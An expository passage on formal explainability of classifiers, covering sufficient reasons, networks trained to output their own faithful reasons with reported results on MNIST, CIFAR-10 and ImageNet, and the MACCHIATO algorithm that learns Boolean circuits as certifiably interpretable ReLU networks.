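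An insufficient explanation can still identify relevant features. For linear classifiers, *Explaining Naive Bayes* found that Anchors and SHAP usually picked features that appear in many exact reasons, though they sometimes missed such features entirely.

A solver can also start from a heuristic explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues use a single solver call to check whether the explanation is sufficient. If it is, they delete unnecessary features from it. If not, they start from all the features and try deleting those outside the explanation first, which tends to keep the features the heuristic chose. Either way, the result is a subset-minimal sufficient reason.

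### Training a network to explain itself

Developers can also change the network instead of the explainer. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) train networks that output a reason along with each decision. The extra output gives every feature a score between 0 and 1, and the features that score at least 0.5 form the reason S.

During training, the network processes each input twice. The second time, the features in S keep their values and the others change. Training minimises

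prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · size loss.

The prediction loss penalises wrong answers, the faithfulness loss penalises decisions that change on the second pass, and the size loss is the sum of the feature scores. Raising ξ gives shorter but less reliable reasons. The developer can take the replacement values from a fixed baseline, random sampling or an attack designed to flip the decision, depending on the kind of sufficiency they want.

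With attacks during training, the results on images were:

| Dataset | Share of input in the reason | Reasons that survived an attack | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 points |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 points |

Producing a reason takes a fraction of a millisecond, although training requires at least twice as much computation as usual. On two language tasks, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, but the reasons included 29 to 54 percent of the text.

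The method does not guarantee that a reason is sufficient or shortest. Nearly one in five ImageNet reasons failed, and surviving an attack is weaker evidence than a proof. In the same MNIST test, 97.5 percent of Anchors' sets survived, yet a verifier found only 25 percent of its sets sufficient for a different MNIST network. The test conditions also differed, so these figures are not directly comparable, but they are a reason for caution about the 99.3 percent. A user who needs proof that a reason is sufficient can run a verifier on it, which takes one check instead of one per feature, although even one check can be slow.

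### Training only readable networks

*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, September 2026) restricts training to networks built from logical formulas. Its algorithm, MACCHIATO, learns a circuit of AND, OR and XOR gates from examples with yes/no features, then translates the circuit into an equivalent ReLU network. An XOR gate outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1.

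The algorithm builds the circuit in stages:

1. It estimates each feature's influence on the errors of the current circuit. A feature's influence is the probability that flipping it changes a function's value.
2. It selects at most K influential features and uses a logic-simplification program called Espresso to find a compact formula that predicts the errors from them.
3. It combines this formula with the circuit by XOR, which flips the circuit's answer wherever the formula predicts an error.

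The certificate covers what the network computes. Identifiable neurons or small groups of neurons carry out the gates exactly, though a single neuron need not have a meaning of its own. The certificate does not show that the learned function is correct. For that, Ghoukasian and Kratsios prove a separate bound. Suppose there are B features and m stages, and the errors at each stage depend on at most log₂ B features. If the algorithm also identifies the influential features, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of wrong answers over all inputs is at most proportional to

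√(m(B + log(m/δ))/T),

where T is the number of training examples.

Identifying the influential features can be the harder condition to meet. The algorithm estimates influence from pairs of examples that differ in a single feature. A million uniformly random examples with 50 features contain about 0.02 such pairs on average, while 10,000 examples with 20 features contain about 950. On random data, the method therefore suits problems with few features, though real data may contain more of these pairs. In tests on synthetic functions that depend on only some of their inputs, the algorithm beat conventionally trained ReLU networks of the same depth and width in several settings, including some with little data, but did worse in others.

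This structure also makes both questions about a decision easier, because any Boolean function is an XOR of ANDs. Writing AND as multiplication, the four-feature function is

x₁ XOR x₂x₃x₄ XOR x₁x₂x₃x₄.

At the all-zero input, every term is 0. Flipping exactly the features in a smallest term makes that term 1 and leaves the others at 0, so the decision changes. Flipping fewer features leaves every term at 0. The minimum number of flips is therefore the size of the smallest term, which is 1 here. A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when it shares a feature with every term, as {x₁, x₂} does. For any other input, a program first rewrites the function so that its variables indicate which features flip.

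Each stage of MACCHIATO adds at most 2ᴷ terms, so five stages with K = 10 add at most 5,120 terms, regardless of the number of features. When K is at most log₂ B, a program with access to the circuit can find the minimum change and check sufficient reasons in polynomial time. Finding a shortest sufficient reason is still NP-hard, because an XOR with one term xᵤxᵥ for each edge uv of a graph encodes vertex cover. For these three queries, such circuits are as c-interpretable as decision diagrams.
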